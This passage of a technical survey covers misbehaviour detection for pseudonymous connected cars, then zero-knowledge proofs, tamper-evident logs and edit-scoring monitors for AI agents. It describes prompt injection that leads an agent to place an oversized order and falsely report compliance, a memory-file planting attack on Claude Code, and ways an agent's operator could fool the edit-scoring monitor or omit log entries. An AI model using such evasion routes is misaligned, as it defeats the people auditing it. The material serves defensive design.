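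Removing the reporter's certificate from a report would better protect the reporter's privacy but would make bad-mouthing easy. Even with certificates, one car could accuse another under 20 different pseudonyms. The misbehaviour authority could detect this by asking a linkage authority whether the accusers' certificates belong to the same car, but it would then be using the procedure for investigating suspects on witnesses.

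### One lie under each of ten names

Suppose 10,000 cars each use ten certificates in a week, and 2% of honest cars' certificates receive one mistaken report each. One cheat sends a single false message under each of its ten certificates, and each message is reported once. The misbehaviour authority then has about 2,010 certificates with one report each. It would miss the cheat if it investigated only certificates with two or more reports, but would mostly be investigating honest drivers if it looked into every reported certificate.

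If the authority could group the certificates by car, the same reports would make the cheat obvious, because all ten of its certificates have reports against them. If mistakes are independent, an honest car has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being reported under five or more of its ten certificates.

The SCMS allows some grouping. During an investigation, the certificate authority can return the encrypted halves of two linkage values, and one linkage authority can say whether they belong to the same car. But 2,010 certificates make about two million pairs, and Brecht and colleagues strongly recommend limiting the number of requests. They mention a possible extension in which the misbehaviour authority submits many values at once and the linkage authority reveals in a controlled way how they are related. In the example, a linkage authority that disclosed only groups of five or more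 would almost certainly return the cheat's ten certificates and nothing else. Brecht and colleagues leave open how much the linkage authorities should disclose and when.

### Following a car without the authorities

Cars that receive the false messages can't question a linkage authority on the road, but they may be able to link the pseudonyms themselves. *A survey on pseudonym changing strategies for Vehicular Ad-Hoc Networks* (2017) describes two ways an eavesdropper can do this. If only one of three cars changes its name, the new name must be that car's. If all three change at once, the eavesdropper can predict where each should be next. A car at 108 km/h moves three metres between messages sent ten times a second, so a new name that appears three metres ahead of a vanished one, at the same speed, almost certainly belongs to the same car. The survey concludes that the only protection is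 to keep the messages from the eavesdropper for a while. If the car does this by falling silent, its neighbours get no warnings from it during that time.

An honest car can use the same method to keep watching a suspicious neighbour. *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2016) calls this implicit linkability and notes that some detection methods need full linkability, which means no name changes. *Misbehavior Detection Using Collective Perception under Privacy Considerations* (2021) observes that many studies assume fixed identities. It recommends linking names only locally or using checks that don't depend on names.

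Local linking fails once the car has driven out of range. This matters for detectors that keep a long-term trust record for each vehicle, such as *CATS* (2025), which was tested in simulated Berlin and Boston traffic. CATS keeps these records partly to catch attackers that alternate between good and bad data. *CATS* criticises a rival system, TruPercept, for forgetting misbehaviour within a few minutes. But a long record is useful only if the receiver can recognise a car it has met before, which changing certificates are meant to prevent.

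### Tracing ghost cars when names change every minute

*A Sybil Attack Traceability Detection Scheme Adapted to Vehicle Pseudonym Change Strategy* (2025) tests a detector on simulated traffic from an extended version of VeReMi, in which attackers invent "ghost" cars and every vehicle changes its pseudonym every 60 seconds. The detector has to find both the ghosts and the real cars that send their messages.

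The detector, a set of decision trees, needs very little history to find ghosts. It uses features such as distance travelled, sudden changes of speed and gaps in transmission. With two seconds of data, just two messages, over 95% of the vehicles it labelled as ghosts were ghosts. Because the test is so short, changing pseudonyms every minute barely affects it.

Attackers are harder to find because they drive like everyone else. The detector therefore also builds a graph of which vehicles were close together and which received each other's messages. Ghosts can't supply a genuine list of received messages, and attackers don't receive messages from their own ghosts. Adding the graph raised the share of attackers found by more than 22% on average. The table compares the full method with an earlier one that requires no training:

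| Data collected | Attackers found, new method | Correct accusations, new method | Attackers found, earlier method | Correct accusations, earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 90.0% | 100.0% | 97.7% | 35.1% |
| 60 seconds | 95.0% | 99.1% | 98.1% | 60.5% |
| 120 seconds | 95.0% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 77.8% |
| 300 seconds | 78.3% | 94.6% | 98.5% | 96.7% |

After 20 seconds, when there is little data, the earlier method finds nearly all attackers but accuses more innocent cars than guilty ones. After five minutes, it beats the new method on both measures. A car on the road that long has used about five names, which may explain the new method's drop to 78.3%, but the experiment had no run in which vehicles kept their names to test this. Name changes alone don't prevent detection, since the earlier method kept improving despite them.

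Building the graph itself reduces privacy, because somebody has to collect records of who received whose messages, when, and at what distance. Changing pseudonyms don't hide much if the records also show cars' positions and the collector can link one pseudonym to the next.

### Judging a car by what the others see

In *collaborative perception*, cars share what their cameras and laser scanners detect as well as their own positions, so a driver can learn of a vehicle hidden behind a lorry. A compromised car can report 20 objects correctly but leave out the one that matters, such as an oncoming car at a left turn. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a trust estimator called SABER for this case.

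An ordinary trust score hides the lie among the correct reports. If the car reports 20 objects correctly and omits one in each of ten rounds, or frames, it has 200 good reports and ten bad ones, and its Beta score is 201/212, or 0.95. A separate score for the missing object would be 1/12, or 0.08. SABER keeps such separate scores, but only where it has grounds for suspicion:

1. It calculates a general score for each car from all its reports, using an earlier method called MATE.
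2. For each car and each nearby object, it runs a CUSUM tally of omissions and another of reports that match no known object. An alarm from either tally triggers a closer check.
3. It estimates the probability q that the object exists from the other cars' reports, weighted by their reliability. The car under assessment has no influence on q.
4. It compares the car's report with q. The agreement is q if the car reports the object, and 1 − q if it omits an object at a place that it claims to see.
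5. It updates a Beta score for this car and object, giving the evidence a weight proportional to |2q − 1|. The car's overall trust can't exceed its lowest score under review, and SABER flags the car if this falls below 0.1.

If the others are 95% sure that an object exists, a car that omits it gets an agreement of only 0.05, which counts at almost full weight. If they are evenly divided, q is 0.5 and the weight is zero, so SABER doesn't penalize a car for reporting or omitting the object.

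Liu and colleagues tested SABER on 688 cases from OPV2V, a simulated dataset, with three to five cars per scene. One car behaved honestly for ten frames and then lied about one object for ten. Cars shared either finished lists of objects or the intermediate data from which a neural network detects them. For the intermediate data, the table shows one of the attack methods tested:

| Attack on one object | Attackers flagged, SABER | Honest cars flagged, SABER | Attackers flagged, MATE | Honest cars flagged, MATE |
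|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding it, object lists | 90.3% | 3.5% | 97.2% | 14.5% |
| Inventing it, object lists | 100.0% | 5.6% | 11.4% | 10.1% |
| Hiding it, intermediate data | 85.9% | 1.3% | 94.7% | 26.0% |
| Inventing it, intermediate data | 87.6% | 1.4% | 34.3% | 20.7% |

MATE catches more cars that hide objects, but only by flagging many more honest ones. SABER flagged fewer attackers (48.7%) when they used a weaker method of hiding objects in the intermediate data, partly because many of these attacks failed and left little to detect. SABER needs to exclude the assessed car from its own reference, q. When Liu and colleagues included it and kept the same threshold, detection fell from 90.3% to 5.5% for hidden objects and from 100% to zero for invented ones.

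SABER assumes that each message has an identifiable sender, and the tests reset all trust histories after 30 frames, so a sender needs to keep the same identity only for that long. At ten frames a second, that is three seconds, so a car that changes certificates every five minutes would rarely do so during an assessment. An attacker, however, can choose when to change. When attackers added invented objects to shared lists, SABER flagged every attacker after ten false frames, but only 26.6% after seven and 1.2% after five. An attacker with 20 valid certificates could switch after every fifth frame and would usually escape detection, unless the receiver used the attacker's position to link the new pseudonym to the old one.

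An attacker who used several pseudonyms at once would do more damage. SABER assumes one attacker among honest witnesses, and even then it can't resolve a dispute between two equally trusted cars if nobody else can see the object. If the attacker used the extra pseudonyms to pose as additional witnesses, they could outvote the honest cars, and an honest car's trust score might fall instead of the attacker's.

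### Who could unmask an honest driver

An authority that can link a cheat's certificates can, in principle, link anyone's. Even without the driver's name, it could soon identify the owner of a car that spends every night at one address and every day at another. The SCMS therefore splits the information needed to link certificates between authorities. Brecht and colleagues require different organisations to run the two authorities in each of these pairs: the registration authority and the certificate authority, the certificate authority and either linkage authority, and the two linkage authorities. Any of these pairs could together work out which certificates belong to one car.

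This protects well against a curious employee or a break-in at one organisation, but less well against a government that can order all the organisations to cooperate. The one-way chain of seeds wouldn't protect past journeys in that case, because each linkage authority stores the car's starting seed and can recalculate every week's seed from it. Anyone who had recorded broadcasts along the roads could then trace where the car had been.

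The split also depends on what the other organisations check before they help. Brecht and colleagues recommend that they require signed requests, limit how many they answer, and keep logs for regular audits. A signature shows who asked, but not that the car misbehaved. Once the misbehaviour authority has a car's two seeds, it can recognise that car every week without publishing anything, so an audit would have to compare the requests with the revocation list. *Towards Deploying a Scalable & Robust Vehicular Identity and Credential Management Infrastructure* (2016) also argues that an authority that knows the car and forwards its request can guess from the timing which certificates the car received. Giving all cars' certificates the same weekly validity period makes that guess harder.

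A threshold can take the decision to identify a car away from the authorities. *Smart Car Privacy* (2025) mentions a technique in which a car that authenticates more often than a set limit becomes identifiable. One way to build this is to make the car's identity the intercept of a straight line. Suppose the identity is 7 and the car picks a secret slope for each five-minute slot, here 3. Its first signature in the slot reveals the point (1, 10), which is consistent with any identity. A second signature in the same slot under another name reveals (2, 13), and the two points give the slope and then the identity, 10 − 3 = 7. A car that uses one name at a time stays anonymous even if all the authorities collude, unless they hold another record linking its names.

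Such a rule would expose a car that posed as 20 cars, but it can only punish violations that a machine can count. A car that lies about its position under one pseudonym at a time never exceeds the limit. To catch it, someone still has to judge whether a message was false and have the power to link the car's certificates.

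## Proving a fact about private data between AI agents

An assessor sometimes needs only one fact about an agent's private data, such as whether an order is within a client's limit. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) presents the Zero-Knowledge Proof Gateway, a system that lets one AI agent prove such a fact to another without revealing the data. In the test case, a trading agent must show a risk agent that a retail client's order is worth at most $10 million. The order is for $7.35 million, but the risk agent learns only that it is within the limit.

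### Why an agent's word is weak evidence

Without such a proof, the trading agent can either send the amount or just state that it checked the order and the order complies. Sending the amount exposes a client's personal data to other agents and to every log that records the message. EU data protection law requires organisations to limit personal data to what is necessary for the purpose, and here the recipient needs only a yes or no.

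The written statement exposes nothing, but an attacker can manipulate it through *prompt injection*, which hides instructions in text that the agent reads, such as an email. The same language model reads the email and writes the statement, so an attack that makes it place an excessive order can also make it claim that the order complies. Even without an attack, language models make mistakes on exact numerical checks and may give different answers to the same question. The statement also doesn't identify the order or the version of the limit, so it is hard to hold anyone to it later.

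Checking a zero-knowledge proof doesn't involve a language model. A compromised agent can still make a false claim, but it can't produce a valid proof of it. Gopalakrishna credits an earlier design, the Aegis Protocol, with the idea of proving that an agent's private data comply with a policy. The Aegis evaluation was a simulation that drew proof times from a statistical distribution, whereas Gopalakrishna ran the actual cryptography.

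### The parts of the gateway

- The *predicate registry* holds the rules that agents may have to prove, such as "order value at most $10 million, version 1". A governance team signs each rule, and the gateway checks the signature every time it reads one. If agents could write their own rules, a compromised agent would register a limit high enough for any order.
- The *gateway* issues requests and verifies proofs. It contains no language model, so hidden instructions can't influence its verdict.
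- The *prover* runs beside the data. It reads the amount and creates the proof, so the amount doesn't have to reach any other agent.
- The *audit log* records the commitment, a hash of the proof, the rule, the two agents and the result, but not the amount. Each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so anyone who edits an old entry breaks the chain.
- The *proof slot* is an extra field, called zk-attach/v0, that carries the commitment and proof inside an MCP tool call or an A2A message. Neither protocol has a standard place for them. The receiving server refuses any order covered by a rule if the proof is missing or invalid.

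For each order, the gateway issues a *nonce*, a number that it will accept only once. The prover includes the nonce, the order's reference, the rule and its version, and both agents' identities in the hash that determines the proof's challenge. The proof is therefore valid only for that request.

### From a commitment to a threshold

The prover first commits to the amount v:

C = vG + rH

Here r is a random number, and G and H are fixed points on an elliptic curve. Anyone can add such points or multiply them by a whole number, but nobody knows a practical way to recover a large random multiplier from the result. Adding rH hides the amount, because every possible amount fits C equally well for some value of r. Without rH, someone could find the amount by calculating G, 2G, 3G and so on until one matched C.

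The prover can't change the amount later unless it knows how G and H are related. If it knew that H = 5G, it could rewrite 7G + 20H as 12G + 19H, which is the same point, and claim to have committed to 12 instead of 7. The system therefore has to use points whose relation nobody knows.

The gateway knows the cap and can subtract C from it:

cap × G − C = (cap − v)G − rH

The result is a commitment to cap − v, with −r as its random number. The gateway can calculate it without knowing v or r. The prover then shows that v and cap − v both fit in n bits, meaning each lies between 0 and 2ⁿ − 1.

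Suppose the cap is 10, the amount is 7, r is 20 and n is 4, so the permitted range is 0 to 15. The prover sends C = 7G + 20H, and the gateway calculates 10G − C = 3G − 20H. Both 7 and 3 fit in four bits, so the prover can complete the proof.

If the amount is 12, the difference is −2. Multiples of G repeat after a fixed number of steps, so the arithmetic works with remainders. If they repeated after 101 steps, −2 would be the same as 99, which needs seven bits. On the curve Gopalakrishna used for the faster version, the number of steps has 76 digits, so −2 becomes a 76-digit number, which doesn't fit in 32 bits.

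The prover also has to show that v fits in four bits. Otherwise, it could commit to −5, because the difference would be 15, which still fits. If v and the difference are both at most 15, their sum is at most 30 and can't wrap around at 101. The sum must then be exactly 10, so neither number can exceed 10.

To prove that the difference fits in four bits, the prover commits to each of its binary digits. For 3 these are 0, 0, 1 and 1, since 3 = 0 × 8 + 0 × 4 + 1 × 2 + 1 × 1. The prover picks the random numbers so that the four commitments, multiplied by 8, 4, 2 and 1, add up to 3G − 20H. It then proves that each commitment contains 0 or 1. Malicious-k-shares uses the same technique to prove that a rating is one of eleven permitted values, but here there are only two permitted values. To reach −2, the prover would need at least one "digit" other than 0 or 1, and it couldn't complete the proof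 for that digit.

A proof that works with binary digits is shorter than one that lists every permitted value. The 32 digits in the trading example cover over four billion values, enough for a limit of $10 million counted in cents.

### Measurements and attacks

Gopalakrishna wrote a digit-by-digit version in Python that is easy to audit, and a faster one based on *Bulletproofs*. A Bulletproofs range proof grows by only 64 bytes when the number of digits doubles. The table shows median results for one 32-bit range on a single virtual processor core:

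| | Bulletproofs | Digit by digit |
|---|---|---|
| Size of proof | 608 bytes | 28.3 KB |
| Time to prove | 6.2 ms | 749 ms |
| Time to verify | 1.0 ms | 766 ms |

Gopalakrishna presents the Bulletproofs figures as those for a threshold proof, but they cover one range, and a threshold needs two. Two separate proofs would take about 12 ms to create and 2 ms to verify. Bulletproofs can also combine both ranges in one proof, which would be 672 bytes according to the size formula. Either option fits the 10 to 50 ms that Gopalakrishna allows for a check during a tool call.

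Combining proofs saves more space and verification time when many checks are due at once. A single proof for sixteen 64-bit ranges took 928 bytes, compared with 10,752 for separate proofs, and 13.7 ms to verify, compared with 28.5. However, it took 173 ms to create, which is too slow for a check during a tool call.

The eleven adversarial experiments include an honest baseline, and all had the expected result. The main attacks were:

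| Attack | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Request a proof for an order of $12.5 million | The prover's software refuses because the statement is false |
| Change one bit of a valid proof, or swap two digit commitments | The proof's equations no longer hold |
| Reuse a valid proof for another request or a new version of the rule | The challenge depends on the nonce and the version |
| Publish a rule without the governance team's signature | The registry rejects it |
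| Edit an old entry in the audit log | The hashes no longer match |
| Use 2 as a "binary digit" | None of 2,000 random forgeries passed verification |

Nineteen further checks tested complete orders over MCP and A2A, including orders with a missing, altered or reused proof. These tests don't prove that the software is secure, which depends on the mathematics of the proof methods. Gopalakrishna calls the 2,000 forgeries a sanity check.

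Gopalakrishna also ran the system on a local cluster and confirmed that its network rules isolated the prover. Connections failed with the rules in place and succeeded without them. The experiments did not include real trades or measurements under production load.

### Limits in deployment

The gateway protects an order only if the order can't bypass it. The rule must also be expressible as arithmetic or logic, which excludes judgements such as whether a message is suitable for a client. Proving that a language model made such a judgement correctly would take far too long, since Gopalakrishna cites about 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters.

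The proof hides the amount, but the gateway and anyone watching the network can still see which rule an agent invoked and how often, and a burst of limit checks reveals that someone is trading. An assessor that could choose the limit freely could also find any 32-bit amount with 32 yes-or-no questions, by halving the range each time. The signed registry prevents this as long as the governance team doesn't publish many different limits for the same amount.

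A valid proof doesn't show that the agent then did what it had permission to do. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, point out that a program can execute a different request from the one in the proof, or that circumstances can change between the proof and the execution. In the trading case, someone might raise an order to $12.5 million after the proof without changing the order's reference. They also note that a proof can't show that the programmed rule matches the intended policy. For example, a client could split a $12.5 million order into two of $6.25 million, each within a $10 million limit per order.

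### A valid proof about a false number

If the trading agent commits to 7 when the real order is for 12, it can create a valid proof that the committed number is below 10. This is the source-integrity gap, which Gopalakrishna considers the main limit on this kind of system, rather than the computation the proofs require.

One remedy is to run the prover beside the firm's order system and have that system sign the commitment, so the agent never handles the amount. Alternatively, the order system can give the agent the amount with a signature that ties it to the commitment. This is less secure because the agent sees the amount, but other agents still don't. Neither arrangement lets a distant verifier confirm which program made the commitment, so Gopalakrishna adds an enclave and its attestation:

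1. The gateway issues one nonce for both the attestation and the proof.
2. A program in the enclave reads the amount and commits to it.
3. The enclave produces a signed attestation with a fingerprint of the program and a hash of the commitment, rule, version, nonce and order reference.
4. The program creates the range proof and includes a hash of the attestation in its challenge.
5. The gateway checks the attestation's signature, fingerprint, nonce and hash, then the range proof, and records the result.

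The hash in the attestation prevents an attacker from combining a genuine attestation with another commitment. The hash in the proof's challenge prevents the attacker from combining a genuine proof with another attestation. The governance team signs the expected fingerprint, as it does the limit, so a compromised agent can't substitute its own program.

Gopalakrishna tested this construction only against a mock authority, whose signing key anyone can derive. The tests show that the software creates, carries and checks the combined evidence correctly, but not that the construction is secure against the machine's owner. On real hardware, the attestation would add several kilobytes to each message, and the gateway would have to check the manufacturer's certificates. Gopalakrishna has not measured how long this would take. Every rebuild of the prover would also change its fingerprint, so the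 governance team would have to approve it again.

A genuine attestation shows which program ran, but not what data it received. Amazon's Nitro enclaves, for example, have no network connection and receive data through a host machine that may not be trustworthy. The enclave would need an encrypted connection to the order system that the host can't read or alter. The program would also need a built-in way to recognise the order system. Otherwise, the host could redirect the connection to a false system without changing the program's fingerprint. Gopalakrishna specifies this connection but has not built it.

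### "At least 95 of my last 100 receipts"

A contractor could use the same arithmetic to prove to an assessor that at least 95 of its last 100 client receipts are positive. Each client signs a receipt containing a commitment to 1 for a good job or 0 for a bad one. The contractor adds up the 100 commitments, subtracts 95G and proves that the result commits to a number that fits in three bits. The proof works with 97 positive receipts, because the result is a commitment to 2, but fails with 94, because the result is a commitment to −1.

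The contractor also has to prove that every receipt contains 0 or 1 and has a valid client signature. To hide its clients' names, it must check the signatures inside the zero-knowledge proof, which requires a more general method than a range proof.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) describes a related proof about behaviour. An agent can prove that its outputs match those of a repeated run to at least a set degree, without revealing the outputs or the prompts. The proof takes about 174 to 750 ms to create, depending on the amount of output, and 1.3 ms to verify. Only one designated auditor can verify it, which stops the agent from looking for a more lenient one but also means that a contractor's next client couldn't check the proof.

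Source integrity is a bigger problem for the receipts than for the order. In the trading case, the amount comes from the firm's order system, and the firm gains nothing by reporting a false amount. The contractor, however, keeps its own receipts and benefits if they look good. Running the proof in an enclave would not solve this, because a correct program would still count whatever receipts the contractor supplied.

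### Receipts that disappear

Suppose the contractor has completed 120 jobs, of which 96 went well and 24 badly. If it discards 20 of the negative receipts, 96 of the remaining 100 are positive, and it can prove the claim. If the failures were spread evenly, only 80 of its last 100 jobs actually went well.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that signatures can't show that a contractor's record is complete. The contractor might have finished 100 jobs and kept every receipt, or finished 120 and discarded 20 receipts. If both histories leave the same receipts, an assessor who sees only those must reach the same verdict in both cases. Confirming that the record is complete would be wrong in the second case, so the assessor can't safely confirm it in either. A hash chain can expose changes to existing entries, but it can't reveal that the contractor never recorded a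 job.

Zhao and colleagues cite a test in which Dai's team made 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications in an agent's log. A hash chain kept by the agent's own software exposed none of them, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28.

Numbering the receipts isn't enough if the contractor assigns the numbers, because it can discard a bad receipt numbered 58 and give 58 to the next client. Zhao and colleagues propose an independent record of actions that the audited party can't alter. A marketplace that handled every job could publish a commitment to the complete list of receipts, though it would know who hired whom. The contractor would then have to prove its claim about the last 100 entries on that list. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) similarly requires a committed set of records, so that omissions can be detected.

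Zhao and colleagues also show that disproving a claim can take much less evidence than confirming it. One unapproved email disproves the claim that a person approved every email, provided the approval records are complete. The contractor's claim is harder to disprove because it allows five bad receipts, so six clients with bad receipts from the period would have to find each other. Because the proof hides the receipts, none of them could tell whether the contractor had counted theirs. Making the contractor accept ratings before it can read them would reduce the problem.

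*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the services an agent calls write the receipts. Each service signs a record of the action and its result, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log that only grows. In the contractor's case, its clients would write the receipts. Creating a receipt takes about 0.45 ms of computing, and checking one takes 0.28 ms. The unencrypted part of a receipt identifies the service and contains a code derived from the agent's access token, so outsiders can see which services the holder of a given token uses.

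The log's operator can prove that a receipt is in the log, but not that they have returned all the matching receipts. If 20 receipts match and the operator returns only ten, those ten still pass every check. Figuera suggests that the operator could sign a statement that the answer is complete, that owners could download the whole log, or that services could publish receipts in several independent logs. None of these helps if the agent acts without calling a participating service, because then there is no receipt to find. Figuera also reports that no services have adopted the system yet.

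### Receipts for jobs that never happened

The contractor can also open 100 client accounts, use them to give itself 100 positive receipts, and prove that its last 100 receipts are positive. The marketplace's complete list wouldn't prevent this, because it would include the invented jobs.

Such receipts would be cheap on the ERC-8004 registries, where a review typically costs a few cents or less and needs no evidence of a job. Requiring a payment for each receipt would exclude many existing reviews. Xiong and colleagues found that reviewers on Base with a history of such payments had written only 5.1% of the feedback. A contractor that owns both accounts could still pay itself and lose only the transaction fees.

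If the proof also hides who signed the receipts, the assessor can't trace the clients' funding. It then has to rely on whoever checks the clients' identities, as with other portable attestations.

Independent clients can invent receipts too. In Figuera's system, a service can sign an old event again with a new time. The owner's software treats receipts that match down to the second as one event, so a copy with a different second counts as a new event. A service that colludes with the agent's operator can also sign a receipt for something that never happened. Figuera suggests comparing receipts from several services involved in the same action, but this wouldn't help with a job that had only one client.

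### Auditing messages after a conversation

*Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents* (Jing and Qi, 2025) describes an earlier system that applies zero-knowledge proofs to whole conversations between agents. Two agents exchange messages over MCP as usual. Afterwards, an agent sends an outside auditor a hash of each message, the number of messages of each type and a proof that these are correct. The auditor can't see the content of the messages but the other agent can, so this system can't replace the gateway when the data must be hidden from the other agent.

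The proof shows only that each message has a set format and one of eight known types, and that the counts and hashes match the messages. Jing and Qi also announce proofs of how many tokens (units of text) an agent used and whether its output is authentic, but the circuit they describe, which defines what the proof checks, covers neither. An auditor could therefore confirm that a conversation contained five requests and three replies, but not that the bill or the work was correct.

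The circuit accepts messages of up to 64 bytes, and the performance test used eight messages per proof. Jing and Qi report that the audit adds less than 4.14% overhead to communication, partly because the agent creates the proof after the conversation ends. Unlike Bulletproofs, their method needs a trusted setup, in which someone generates shared parameters in advance. Anyone who kept the secret numbers from that process could forge proofs.

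The hashes also weaken the promised privacy, because they contain no random number like the r in a commitment. The auditor can hash a guess and see whether it matches. In the simple format that the circuit checks, a message contains little more than its type, so eight guesses would be enough.

An agent could leave out messages before it creates the proof. The other agent could expose this by submitting hashes of its own copies, but the published protocol has no step where the auditor compares the two lists. Even that comparison would fail if both agents agreed to omit the same messages or invented the whole conversation.

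## Inspecting an agent's private files and code

A range proof can show that a hidden number is below a limit, but not whether a contractor's hidden instructions include collecting passwords, because that depends on what the text means. Letting the assessor read the instructions could expose trade secrets or client data. Two kinds of system let an assessor judge such files without receiving them. One turns each change to a file into a list of numbers and scores the list. The other has a language model read the files inside an enclave and releases only a verdict.

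### How a trait becomes a direction

Many AI agents take their instructions from text files. *Skill files* describe how to do particular tasks, and *memory files* carry information from one session to the next. Agents often edit these files themselves, so an assessment can soon be out of date. In *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, Leshin, Shah and Timmis (2026) describe a protocol from their organisation, Project VAIL, that scores each edit. They cite an attack in which Cisco researchers planted instructions in Claude Code's memory file, silently changing its behaviour in later sessions and other projects.

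The protocol uses an *embedding model*, which turns a text into a list of numbers (here 4,096) so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list defines a direction in a space with 4,096 dimensions. To measure a trait, such as a tendency to seek sensitive data, the researchers train a scoring rule on pairs of old and new skill files:

1. The embedding model converts both versions, and the program scales each list to length 1.
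2. The program subtracts the old list from the new one and scales the difference, d, to length 1.
3. People label each edit from −1 (much safer with data) to +1 (much more data-seeking).
4. The program finds the *trait vector* w and the constant b for which w · d + b comes closest to the labels.

The last step uses ridge regression, which penalises large values in w. Without the penalty, many different vectors would fit the labels perfectly, because there are 4,096 values to choose and only 68 examples. The penalty also pulls the scores towards zero. In the test, all the scores stayed within ±0.4, although the labels could range from −1 to +1.

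To score a new edit, the program calculates the edit's d, then w · d + b. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and an edit moved a file from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8). The difference is (−0.4, 0.8), or (−0.45, 0.89) after scaling to length 1. If w is (0.1, 0.4) and b is 0, the score is 0.31, which is positive, so the edit made the skill more data-seeking.

### Four steps between two agents

In the protocol, a *runtime server* that both agents trust stands between the assessor and the subject:

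1. The assessor asks the server to evaluate the contractor for a trait.
2. The contractor accepts the task and receives a program from the server that turns files into difference vectors.
3. The contractor runs the program on the old and new versions of its skill files and sends the vectors to the server.
4. The server applies the trait vector and gives the assessor the score.

The contractor doesn't have to show the assessor its files or run code the assessor chooses. The server calculates the score so that the contractor can't simply report a good one. The contractor would reveal less if it calculated the score itself and sent only that number, but it would need the trait vector, and could then reword a harmful edit until the score looked harmless.

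### 62 of 68 edits

Leshin and colleagues tested the method on 63 public skill files. They edited each one to clearly increase or decrease data-seeking, and made both kinds of edit to five of them, which gave 68 pairs of original and edited files. They labelled some pairs themselves and had a language model label the rest, then checked and corrected its labels. They scored each edit with a trait vector trained on the other 67 pairs.

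The method got the direction of 62 of the 68 edits right (91.2%). Its scores also put the edits in roughly the same order as the labels, with a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 means an identical order. The six edits it got wrong had scores close to zero, averaging 0.085 in absolute value.

Signature rules, which looked for words such as "send" near words such as "password", got 63.2% right. No rule applied to 14 of the edits. If the 63.2% counts these as errors, the rules were right on 43 of the other 54, or about 80%. GPT-5.4, a frontier language model that read the edits, got all 68 right. The trait vector did much better than the rules but worse than GPT-5.4.

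With only 68 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the 91.2% runs from about 82% to 96%. A larger source of doubt is that every edit in the test moved clearly in one direction, while most real edits have nothing to do with sensitive data. The test therefore doesn't show how often the method raises false alarms. If five of a contractor's next 1,000 edits are harmful and the method raises an alarm on 5% of the harmless ones, the assessor will get about 50 false alarms and at most five true ones.

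The edits were also synthetic, so the trait vector may partly reflect how their writers phrase things. The labels describe the text, not what an agent did after reading it. The test covers one trait and one collection of skills, and none of the edits was written to deceive the method.

Deception may not be hard, because scaling every difference to length 1 discards information about the size of the edit. Suppose a harmful instruction would score 0.3 on its own, and the contractor adds it during a harmless rewrite that moves the embedding three times as far in an unrelated direction. If the two changes add, the score falls to 0.3 / √10, or about 0.09, within the range where the method made its mistakes.

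Leshin and colleagues also ran the whole system on an agent they use as an engineering assistant, which played both the assessor and the contractor. An edit that added remote login and the creation of virtual machines received the largest score. This result is sensible, but the test involved no second party with anything to hide. The method does not cover files without an earlier version, and the researchers recommend reviewing those by hand.

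### What the vectors give away

The server receives only the vectors, and Leshin and colleagues didn't test how much text it could recover from them. Much depends on whether the server knows the old version of the file. A contractor may well start from a public skill, like the 63 in the test. The server supplied the embedding program, so it can run the program on the public file and get the old embedding, (1, 0) in the earlier example. The new embedding must lie in the direction d = (−0.45, 0.89) from there and must have length 1. Apart from the old embedding itself, only one point meets both conditions:

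new = old − 2 × (old · d) × d

This gives (0.6, 0.8), the exact embedding of the new file. A server that knows the old version can therefore recover the new embedding from the scaled difference. Any method that can recover text from ordinary embeddings would work on these too. The server can then use the new embedding to recover the next one, so one public file lets it follow every later version.

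If the server doesn't know the old version, the vector mixes two unknown texts, and recovering either is harder. The server can still test guesses by embedding a likely pair of files and comparing the result with the vector. At 16 bits per number, a vector can hold 65,536 bits, compared with one bit for a yes-or-no verdict. That is only an upper limit on what the vector could reveal, but the format itself does little to restrict it.

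In the researchers' own deployment, the text didn't stay with the contractor either, because the program sent the files to an embedding model on Google's cloud for conversion. A contractor could avoid this by running the embedding model on its own hardware.

### Files that the contractor leaves out

A contractor with a harmful skill file can leave the file out of the folder it evaluates or run the program on a clean copy. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol doesn't prevent either, and intend it for agents that already have a working relationship. The contractor could also skip the program and send the vector of some harmless edit. The researchers suggest adding a secret code to the program's output so that the server can recognise genuine results. But the contractor could read the secret, because the program containing it would be on the contractor's machine.

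They also suggest a hash chain, in which the contractor sends a hash of each old and new file and the assessor's next request refers to the latest new-file hash. This stops the contractor from quietly starting the next evaluation from a different version but, as with a log of jobs, the assessor can't use it to detect what the contractor leaves out.

For hidden files, they propose a *Merkle tree*, a commitment to a set of files, but don't work out the design. With eight files, the contractor hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, then two, then one, called the root. Changing any file changes the root. To prove that file 3 is in the tree, the contractor reveals its hash and three others: the hash of file 4, the combined hash of files 1 and 2, and the combined hash of files 5 to 8. Anyone can recalculate the root from these. For 1,000 files, ten extra hashes are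 enough.

If the contractor published the root before each evaluation, the server could demand a vector for every file in the tree, and the contractor couldn't swap files afterwards. But the contractor could still build the tree from a clean folder while its agent worked from another. Closing this source-integrity gap requires evidence of which files the agent loads.

### A language model that reads the code in private

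Enclaves can provide some of that evidence. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026), a survey of how the two technologies can be combined, describes "verifiable LLM audits", in which a language model inside an enclave inspects an agent's private code. According to the survey, simpler methods are inadequate. An ordinary attestation of private code shows that some program is running correctly, but not whether it is safe. A zero-knowledge proof about a piece of code doesn't show that the agent is running that code, and a property such as "contains no backdoor" is very hard to express as arithmetic.

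The survey takes the idea from Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (2026), in *πCreds*. In their example, Bob runs a bill-payment service, and Alice wants assurance that it deletes customers' card numbers after processing. Bob doesn't want to reveal his code. The audit takes four steps:

1. The enclave creates a key pair. Its attestation ties the public key to the program and its configuration, which includes the model, the prompt and the permitted data sources.
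2. Bob checks the attestation, then sends the enclave his login details for the place where he stores the code, encrypted with that key.
3. The enclave fetches the code and runs the language model on it.
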